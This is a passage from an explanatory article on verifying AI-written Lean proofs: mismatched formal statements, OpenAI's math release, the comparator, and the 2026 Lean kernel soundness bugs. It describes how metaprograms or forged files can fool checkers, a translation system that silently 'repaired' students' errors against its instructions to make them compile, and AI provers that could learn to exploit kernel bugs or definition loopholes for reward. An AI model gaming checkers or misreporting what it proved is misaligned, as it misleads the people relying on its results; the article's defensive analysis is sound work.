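To check the criterion, let M be the next number on the list. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (the next power of d − 1)/(d − 1), where the 1 in the numerator is subtracted from the power itself. That next power is at least M, so the sum for each base is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the earlier numbers add up to at least M − 1, as the criterion requires.

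The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes the ones, so the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and fails the criterion at the first step. The bases must also have no common factor, because any common factor would divide every sum.

Aristotle proved the version with the ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed in Nguyễn's thread that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two 1997 problem collections. The proof did not answer the harder question from 1996. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant to ask the harder question in 1997 too and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation.

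This history explains why two descriptions of the result seem to conflict. In Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, says he believes the Lean code was a faithful version of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture, while the mathematician Terence Tao says Aristotle solved a "weaker version". Both were right, because Alexeev was comparing the code with the website and Tao was comparing it with what Erdős and his co-authors had asked in 1996.

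There was also a translation error, but it was harmless. The statement in the Formal Conjectures collection had an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* notes that Aristotle's proof never used it, so the Lean theorem did match the question on the website. A reader comparing the two texts would not have noticed the important omission, because it was already there in 1997.

Aristotle solved problem 481 within days of problem 124, and Bloom placed both at the easy end of the collection. Problem 728, about when products of factorials divide one another, followed in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, produced a Lean proof, and Sothanaphan then wrote a human-readable version. This problem's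 source was also flawed, and it is the only case that *Formal Conjectures* lists under mathematical errors in the original text. For problem 650, GPT-5.4 Pro drafted a proof with a gap, which Aristotle filled while writing the Lean version.

AI solutions in ordinary language have a much worse record on these problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct", and argues that a complete Lean proof prevents such failures. It prevents those caused by faulty reasoning, but a valid answer to a misread question can also have a complete Lean proof. Problem 124 comes close to being an example.

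### How often statements are wrong

Formal statements can contain errors even when people write and review them carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems from this leading journal into Lean by hand and then reviewed the translations. In three further rounds of checking, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. For seven other papers, the Lean version was correct but the printed theorem was false because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed everything before publication.

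An audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the original. Four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, and they were the only ones that could have given a prover credit for solving less than the real problem. The audit covered a mixture of solved research problems and simpler supporting results, so the share of mismatches among open conjectures could differ. People keep finding errors in the wider collection, which had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes by 2 October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*.

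Errors also spread when benchmarks reuse statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, took 50 of its Lean statements from Formal Conjectures. Most provers have reported scores on miniF2F, an older set of 488 competition and textbook problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 of miniF2F's statements were impossible to prove and that others had much simpler goals than the original problems. Harmonic had corrected its own copy earlier, and its *One month in* mentions several theorems that had become trivial or impossible in Lean.

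Checks of AI-translated statements often use small samples. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a check of seven translations of research results. All seven compiled, but three were wrong. One had a `sorry` inside its central definition, one stated only half of an "if and only if", and one replaced the random event in a probability theorem with something trivial. The translation model had been picked for its performance on the four papers it got right, so the true error rate may be higher than three in seven.

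*LeanSide* (2026) has more data, and its results are more worrying. It describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (about 2%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean could not compile the faithful translation, so the system kept revising it until it compiled, correcting the student's mistake even though it had been instructed to preserve such mistakes.

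Most translators, including Aristotle's, use Lean's error messages in this way. This helps with finding proofs, but a user who wants to know whether a subtly false conjecture is true could receive a correct proof of a repaired version, with no sign that the conjecture has changed.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the problem of matching statements on a larger scale than before. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI posted 722 papers with results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how it posed the other problems to the model.

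OpenAI said in its notes that the papers in the collection are at different stages of verification and that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, as one would expect if the Lean files kept errors out, but this is weak evidence because a single sign error accounts for all three withdrawals.

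About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A "complete" file proves its own theorem without gaps, but that theorem may not be the main one in the paper, as with about 38 of the 290 that Xena counted.

The paper on Lech's conjecture is one of these cases. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly a geometric object behaves at a point. It says that this number can't decrease when one passes from one algebraic structure to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on dimension or on the number systems involved, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still calls impressive. OpenAI set this corollary as the target for the comparator,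 so the comparator can confirm that the file proves exactly what it should, but a reader may still wrongly think that Lean has checked the full conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, suspects the same problem with the paper on the homotopy hypothesis.

Buzzard offers an innocent explanation. His impression is that OpenAI published while some of the Lean work was unfinished and included what it had. However, *OpenAI Math Collection* puts the same "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has a formalization, whether the code covers the main theorem or a corollary.

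The remaining 250 or so files do at least state a version of the main theorem. In mid-November, Buzzard knew of no systematic comparison between these statements and the papers, though he had no reason to think that any of them would fail to match. There is no technical obstacle to making one, but someone who knows both Lean and the relevant field has to check each file, and the release covers most areas of mathematics.

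### One exotic sphere, and infinitely many

In December 2026, OpenAI posted a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A four-dimensional sphere is the four-dimensional analogue of the surface of a ball. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as this sphere is also equivalent to it in the stricter sense of calculus, where the maps between them can have no corners or creases. A smooth space that has the same overall shape as the sphere but is not equivalent to it in this stricter sense is called an exotic four-sphere.

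OpenAI released six papers, totaling about 465 pages, and one Lean theorem, which states that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the theorem passed a public build with the three standard axioms and no gaps. That build mattered because OpenAI had not run Lean or the comparator when it added the files to its collection, according to 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026).

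One exotic sphere is enough to refute the conjecture, so the Lean proof fully supports the headline that the conjecture is false. The papers also claim infinitely many exotic four-spheres and the exact value of a geometric quantity, the Yamabe invariant, for one of them. OpenAI states in its release note that the Lean theorem covers neither claim. The Lech paper has the same kind of gap, but here the checked part is the famous part, and the developer described the limits itself.

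The argument in the lead paper is also unchecked. It tells the spheres apart with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics, so a mistake in the lead paper would not affect the Lean theorem. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison, who helped invent the "lasagna modules" that the Khovanov argument depends on, notes with regret that this argument has no Lean proof yet and invites volunteers and their AI systems to help write one.

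A Lean theorem meant to refute a conjecture has to state that conjecture's negation accurately, because any forgotten condition could let in a trivial counterexample, as 0 did with Fermat. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) sets out the Lean statement, which OpenAI adapted from one already in Mathlib. It covers smooth four-dimensional spaces in which any two points can be separated and which have the homotopy type (roughly, the overall shape) of the four-sphere. Textbooks usually add that the space is closed, meaning finite in extent and without an edge. The Lean version doesn't mention finite extent, but this omission is harmless, like the missing condition on c in the repaired Fermat statement, because a four-dimensional space that goes on forever can't have the homotopy type of a four-sphere.

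The statement fits in a few lines because Mathlib already defines smooth spaces, spheres and smooth maps. Go Check Yourself scanned 327,902 lines of the supporting code for forbidden shortcuts and found none, though it had not yet compiled the proof. It also plans to audit the definitions inside the proof, including the construction of the exotic sphere. That audit would help anyone who wants to understand the argument, but it isn't needed to trust the conclusion. The final theorem doesn't mention those definitions, so the conjecture would still be false even if the code's "monopoles" turned out to be something else.

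### Statements that need thousands of lines

Mathlib lacks definitions for much of modern mathematics, so some formal statements require a lot of code. In Nguyễn's thread in 2025, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two numbers attached to a type of curve. He wrote that Mathlib defined the curves but neither of the numbers.

The Hodge conjecture has the same difficulty. It says, very roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Mathlib lacks the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes with those features, and defining it requires layers of other definitions. In November 2026, the version proposed for Formal Conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

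Another case is the classification of finite simple groups, which are to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of them contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. These lines define all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks most of these groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He argues on Xena that by far the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

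The classification of finite simple groups says that every such group appears on a certain list. If the code defines one of the sporadic groups wrongly and describes some other group instead, the real one is missing from the list. The theorem as coded is then false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. An accepted proof therefore rules out this kind of error without anyone having to read the definitions.

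This argument is much weaker against a list that is too long. If a faulty definition also let in groups that are not simple, every finite simple group would still be on the list. If the list included all finite groups, the theorem would be trivial. To help rule this out, one could also prove that every group on the list is simple, and that each sporadic group has the number of elements that mathematicians have calculated for it.

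Knowing how hard a theorem is also helps. Mathematicians needed decades and thousands of pages to prove the classification, so an AI proof that follows a similar path is unlikely to rely on a trivial definition. By contrast, nobody knows how hard an open problem is. A surprisingly short proof is a reason to recheck the statement, as with problem 124, but a long proof is only weak evidence that the statement is faithful. Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures audit were at least as hard as the problems they misrepresented, so even a difficult proof may be of the wrong statement.

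The *Annals* statements are consistent with this. Lean proofs now exist for 40 of the 50, all found by Axiom's prover, and nobody has discovered another mismatch since publication. But the most useful errors had been removed before publication, so the proofs had fewer left to expose. A conjecture's statement gets no such support until someone proves the conjecture, so the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture need other tests.

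### Ways to check a statement

The first check is expert review, which Formal Conjectures requires for every contribution. In the *Annals* project, AI models found 11 mistakes in the statements that experts had overlooked. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which evaluates translations of 227 textbook statements, a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three outputs that Lean could show to be unfaithful. A two-stage review that began with an AI model missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. People and models seem to make partly different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

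Reviewers also need to know which code to read. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggests tracing the main theorem back through the definitions it uses and copying those definitions, without proofs, into a separate file for people to inspect. For the classification, this would reduce the reading from 250,000 lines to about 5,600. It also guards against code elsewhere in the project that quietly changes what a symbol means.

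Test lemmas are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. An attempt to prove that 1 + x is one of the polynomials with odd coefficients would have failed, and the definition's author would have found the mistake in minutes. The best tests are ones that only the intended object can satisfy. Jason Rute credits the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier project to formalize a difficult modern theorem, with this approach. An AI system can write the proofs, since Lean checks them, but people should choose the tests or at least read them.

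More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts about definitions. The project also uses AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove its conjectures, and *Formal Conjectures* says that the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly expose faulty statements. These attempts take little effort and can run unattended. They are best at detecting statements that are false or far too easy, and will rarely detect one that merely differs from the intended conjecture.

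Back-translation asks a model to turn the Lean code into English, so that someone who can't read Lean can compare the English with the original. This would help many of Aristotle's users, but the English version can be wrong too. Of the 40 steps that *LeanSide* misrepresented, three involved errors in both directions, and one involved an error only in the translation back into English. Names can also mislead the model. If a definition is called `FermatsLastTheorem`, the model may well describe Fermat's theorem and overlook the zeros. Hiding names and comments from the model before it translates would be a sensible precaution.

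Independent restatement is the strongest of these remedies. Someone who has not seen the generator's code writes the theorem in Lean, and the proof has to match that version. This works best if the statement existed before the proof, because then nobody could have adjusted it to suit the result. In 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection supplied such statements for several major announcements. Lean proofs of its existing statements confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and the solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. For the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI used the collection's statement with cosmetic changes. That statement has four alternatives, following the official prize problem, and OpenAI's theorem establishes the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

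Two independent formalizations can still contain the same mistake if it comes from their shared source. If two people had formalized problem 124 from the 1997 wording, they would have agreed and both missed the harder question. Catching such a mistake requires checking the original papers or asking the person who posed the problem, as the AlphaProof Nexus team did with Green.

Restatement is also much easier for famous problems. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, calls for a public stock of "challenge files", each with a trusted statement of an open problem. The Riemann hypothesis already has a well-examined statement in Mathlib. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow pointed out that a new theorem in a preprint is harder because no one has stated it before. Even if the author cooperates, he noted, an ordinary referee will struggle to tell whether the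 Lean theorem matches the one in the text. He proposed setting that problem aside for the time being, but just over nine months later OpenAI released hundreds of such preprints in one day.

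## Whether the proof checker can be wrong

A faithful statement is of little use if the checker accepts a bad proof of it. In late July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean offers several checks, and the value of a check depends on which one someone ran, so both of the extreme positions that Xena describes go too far. Some people take any paper that comes with a Lean file to be correct. Others argue that a Lean check means very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may well have more, and because AI systems cheat when they can.

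### From check marks to external checkers

The Lean Language Reference lists ways to check a proof, in order of strictness. The first is the pair of blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This check catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and errors caused by accidental bugs in tactics. The reader still has to trust the imported files, which may contain gaps or false axioms.

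The second check, `#print axioms`, exposes both. It guards well against mistakes but less well against deception, because Lean lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes a file. Tactics are the most familiar kind, but a metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. `#print axioms` can still show a clean list of axioms for such a theorem.

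The third check, `lean4checker`, catches this trick. When Lean builds a project, it saves the results in compiled files, and `lean4checker` sends everything in those files through the kernel again. It also catches accidental bugs in how Lean tracks what it has checked, for example when it works on several proofs at once. However, it assumes that the compiled files have a valid format, so an attacker could fool it with a forged file. Building a hostile project also runs its metaprograms, which could take over the computer before the check begins, or change how Lean reads the theorem so that a familiar symbol means something else.

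The comparator deals with all of these attacks. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, it builds the trusted statement file and the proposed solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can change, and exports both in a simpler format. It then makes three checks outside the sandbox:

- Everything that the trusted statement refers to is the same in both exports.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.
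- The kernel accepts the whole solution when it checks it again.

The Lean project developed the comparator for AIMO, a series of competitions for AI systems. The organizers needed to judge proofs from entrants they had no reason to trust, so the comparator never runs a solution's own code in the process that gives the verdict.

Anyone using the checker still has to trust the statement file, everything that file imports, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox has a known weakness, which the recommended command works around until Linux 7.1 fixes it. The user must also not have compiled the solution on the same machine before running the check, because compiling it could have altered the statement file.

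The comparator's guarantee is weaker if the statement file leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. To settle a conjecture, someone might ask for a statement X and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to X, expecting X to be "true" or "false". A solver can supply the conjecture itself as X, and the comparator will accept the trivial proof. Reservoir therefore says that a person or another tool must inspect every such answer. AlphaProof's team had the same problem with olympiad questions that asked for an answer.

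The checks described so far all rely on Lean's official kernel. An external checker, such as Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, reads the export and checks each step with its own code. Running the comparator with nanoda as well weakens the assumption "Lean's kernel is correct" to "Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct". De Moura announced in October 2026 that Lean 4.35.0 includes a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer in that case.

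Even this depends on Lean's logic being consistent and the exporter working correctly, because a faulty export could cause every checker that uses it to give a wrong result. The trusted statement also has to mean what people think it means.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Some proofs need calculations that would take the kernel too long. Lean can run them as compiled programs, but this adds a lot to the trusted base. Here are two proofs of the multiplication from the first section:

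```lean
theorem product_one : 83 * 97 = 8051 := by decide
theorem product_two : 83 * 97 = 8051 := by native_decide
```

The kernel does the calculation itself for the first theorem. For the second, Lean turns the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the result is correct. The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the multiplication.

A reader of the second proof must therefore trust Lean's compiler. Many library functions have a logical definition for proofs and a faster version for compiled programs, and the reader must also trust that the two agree. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-behaved tactics, which use it in a fixed and vetted way. General use is riskier because an attacker needs only one function whose two versions differ. External checkers have no access to Lean's compiler, so they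 can't check these proofs.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, reports such a difference. The company's researchers found it while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6, in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. This made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty string was equal to a non-empty one, and to use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

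Blue check marks appeared beside the theorem, but its list of axioms had a fourth entry after the usual three, with `native_decide` in its name. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The kernel had correctly derived a false theorem from a false axiom, so the argument from acceptance to truth failed at its third premise, about axioms, rather than its second, about the soundness of the checker. Lean's developers fixed the difference within five days of the report.

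### The kernel bugs of 2026

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, since a clean list of axioms doesn't reveal them. People who look for them usually try to prove `False`, which has no valid proof and implies every other statement.

Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in proof assistants. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, a widely used proof assistant, but none in Lean's official kernel. A failed search is only limited evidence of soundness, because a better searcher may succeed. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

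Lean's kernel should reject any definition that contains a variable nothing has introduced, but it skipped this check for one kind of declaration. A metaprogram could use the gap to prove `False`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, which announced the fix, the attack worked only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. A hostile metaprogram running there already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The comparator was not affected because it runs the two in separate processes.

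The next bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 28 July, did affect the comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture without any gaps. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The supposed disproof did not rely on the Collatz procedure, and the same bug could have been used to "prove" the conjecture just as easily.

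The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive types are nested, meaning their definitions use the type itself inside another type. A family tree, for instance, could consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner part, here the list of trees, with an auxiliary type it creates.

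Some types also take an extra argument that none of their contents use. The kernel's replacement left these arguments out, and the kernel never checked them, so it could accept an argument that made no sense, which could lead to a proof of `False`. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic, which forbids such arguments.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, although nanoda did check these arguments. The version he used was a week old and had a different bug. When an expression takes one component out of a structured object, a checker should confirm the object's type, but the old nanoda did not compare the type's name. The file put an invalid expression of this kind where Lean's kernel did not check, and nanoda checked it but wrongly accepted it.

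Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version already contained the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

After the fix, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one possible bug. Two of the five could affect someone who ran the comparator without an external checker. Nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records a later fix to how the official kernel remembers which expressions it has found equal.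 Here too, other kernels rejected the bad proof.

Researchers have found soundness bugs in many systems besides Lean, including Isabelle, which Paulson helped create. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he gives this as his reason for not gloating about the Collatz case. A soundness bug doesn't make earlier theorems false. Because Lean keeps complete proofs, anyone can run the old ones through a corrected kernel, and a proof that never relied on the bug should pass again.

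Because the Collatz bug and all of Selsam's bugs could be reached only through metaprogramming, some people proposed that Lean restrict it. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input whatever its source, or the rest of Lean becomes part of the trusted base. A ban on metaprograms could still make cheating harder for an AI system that can only submit source code, but it would not make the kernel sound.

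### Are two checkers a million times better than one?

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only one invalid proof in a million gets past both. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last factor is still 1 in 1,000, and the answer is one in a million. If the second checker tends to fail on the same proofs as the first, the last factor is larger.

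Shared code is an obvious reason for this. Lean4lean is an external checker written in Lean itself, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2023) introduced it as essentially a "direct port of the C++ code" in the official kernel. Suppose that half of the official kernel's failures come from parts that lean4lean copied faithfully. Then lean4lean also accepts at least half of the invalid proofs that the official kernel accepts, so at least one invalid proof in 2,000 gets past both. That is 500 times the rate that independence would give. In the Collatz case, the two were not independent because lean4lean had inherited the same missing check.

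Lean4lean can still catch other kinds of failure. For instance, memory corruption in the C++ program may not recur in Lean4lean, which is written in another language.

Separately written checkers can also fail together, because programmers find the same parts of a task hard. The Lean Kernel Arena, the Lean project's public testing site, shows how often this happens. In late November 2026, it listed results for 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven checkers, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some of them declined or failed to finish many tests. The other nine accepted 29 invalid proofs between them.

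Six of those 29 wrong acceptances came from a single test about nested types. If each checker's errors had fallen on tests at random and independently, the chance of six checkers wrongly accepting any one test would have been less than 1 in 90,000. Judging by their names, the six checkers include two pairs of related programs, so shared code probably explains part of the pattern. The difficulty of nested types may explain some of the rest. The Arena collects awkward cases on purpose, so these numbers don't give error rates for ordinary proofs. They are still a reason not to multiply the checkers' error rates to estimate the chance that several would accept the same wrong proof.

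A deliberate search for bugs also undermines the multiplication. The one-in-a-million figure applies to an invalid proof picked at random, but an attacker picks the proof after studying both checkers. If it takes 100 hours to find a bug in each checker, finding both takes about 200 hours, not 100 × 100 = 10,000. The attacker must also exploit both bugs in one file, which may be hard or even impossible, but Kumar's file shows that it can be done. Such a file passes both checkers every time until one of them changes.

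A second checker gives an attacker more to do and shortens the time in which an attack can work. For example, if each checker has a known but unfixed bug on 5% of days, and those days are unrelated, both have one on 0.25% of days, or about one day a year. These figures hold only for people who update promptly. The current nanoda would have caught the Collatz file, but the week-old version would have missed it. De Moura also concludes that independent checking still works but that users need current versions of both programs. The comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and tracks its updates daily.

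Using two checkers instead of one therefore helps a lot against accidental errors, but less against a capable attacker. A third or fourth checker helps most if it has different authors, is written in a different programming language and handles the difficult parts differently.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

The Lean Kernel Arena exists partly to encourage this variety of checkers. They include programs in Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and TeX, a language for typesetting. Each bug found in one checker can become a test for the other checkers. The Collatz bug is now one of these tests. The Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that Lean 4.28.0, an older release, also accepts the bad proof. By late November, only one of the 36 checkers still accepted it.

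Unlike tests, a correctness proof could rule out bugs nobody has thought of, at least in the checker's own code. Carneiro intended such a proof for lean4lean from the beginning. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of the checker, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug. The proof had not reached inductive types when the Collatz file appeared. De Moura says finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

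Breitner did not want to wait, so at the end of July he started with a different idea, a modified nanoda that would justify every step as it went along (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). For example, each time the checker decided that two expressions were equal, it would also have to prove in a small separate system that they stood for the same set. Each accepted proof would then come with its own justification, so nobody would need to prove the whole checker correct. With Claude's help, he got this to work on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

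His next checker, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker, in Lean, and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the types can be interpreted as sets so that all the accepted theorems are true. If the assumptions behind this proof hold, con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, because `False` can't be true in any model.

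One assumption is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency.

Another assumption is that the proof about con-leche is itself valid. Lean's official kernel checked it, which is somewhat circular because con-leche is supposed to guard against errors in that kernel. The circularity is less of a concern because a kernel bug would matter only if the consistency proof happened to exploit it, and other kernels can check the proof too. The Lean Kernel Arena's tests include an export of the con-leche project, which the nanoda kernel accepts. As with any theorem, someone also has to read the formal statement of consistency and confirm that it expresses the intended claim.

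The proof is also about con-leche's source code, not the compiled program. That program depends on the compiler and on Lean's runtime, including a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. An error in any of these could make a correct algorithm give a wrong answer.

Breitner built con-ron to reduce this last risk. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. If con-leche accepts a bad proof because of an error in Lean's compiler, con-ron would accept it only if Rust's compiler had a matching error, which de Moura considers very unlikely. But the two checkers share an algorithm and the proof that it is consistent, so a mistake in that proof would affect both. Nanoda, whose author wrote it without such a proof, is still useful as a third check.

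Neither verified checker handles every proof. In the Arena's results, each declined three of the 97 invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones, including the proofs for Cedar, Amazon's permissions language from the first section. Declining a proof is safe, but it leaves the user without the extra assurance. People used these tools on a famous problem within months of their first release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean all accepted that proof in November 2026.

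### Would an AI prover exploit a bug?

The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. Breitner, however, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He has only seen "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

These views are compatible, because the documentation describes what to guard against and Breitner is reporting what he has seen so far. His evidence carries some weight because he builds the checkers and follows the reports closely. But it can't cover an exploit that nobody noticed, and it comes from a period when models were only just becoming able to find such bugs. Hulin and Selsam had shown only a few months before he wrote that models can find them in Lean's kernel when asked.

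Models already sometimes get around more basic checks, for example by using a loophole in a definition, and training could encourage them to exploit bugs in the kernel too. A system trained on Lean's feedback, as AlphaProof was, gets the same reward for a valid proof as for an invalid one that the kernel accepts. If it found a kernel bug during training, it would learn to use the bug again, without anything like an intention to deceive. Developers can lower this risk by rechecking accepted proofs with an external checker before rewarding them.

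The stricter checks take little enough processor time that most projects can run them without first settling the question of motive. On the Arena's standardized measure of processor time, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds.

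## Checking proofs of millions of lines: Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis

Two AI-written proofs from autumn 2026 are about five and seven times as long as Mathlib. Nobody can read that much code. At one line a second, eight hours a day, the longer proof would take about 590 days to read. When an ordinary paper comes with a Lean file, a referee can still follow the argument and may notice if something is wrong. These proofs have no such second check. Few computers can compile them, so most people also have to rely on someone else to run Lean.

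### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had written a complete proof in Lean. The work took 11 days and produced over 13.4 million lines, according to the Xena Project's post *FLT* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the post, has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem.

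Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox on his own machine, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but the machine quickly ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled there, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and the comparator accepted the proof.

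The outside expert therefore ran his check on a computer the developer had lent him. There is no sign that this affected the result. The code is public, so anyone with a similar machine can repeat the check, though few people have one.

The new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for a multiple would give a solution for the smaller exponent, so it is enough to prove the theorem for 4 and the odd primes. Fermat proved it for 4, and an earlier Lean project had covered the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

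Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so he thinks the formalization adds almost nothing to the mathematics, though it shows what AI can now formalize. A mistake in the checking would have misled nobody about whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians had no accepted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a mistake there could have misled them.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

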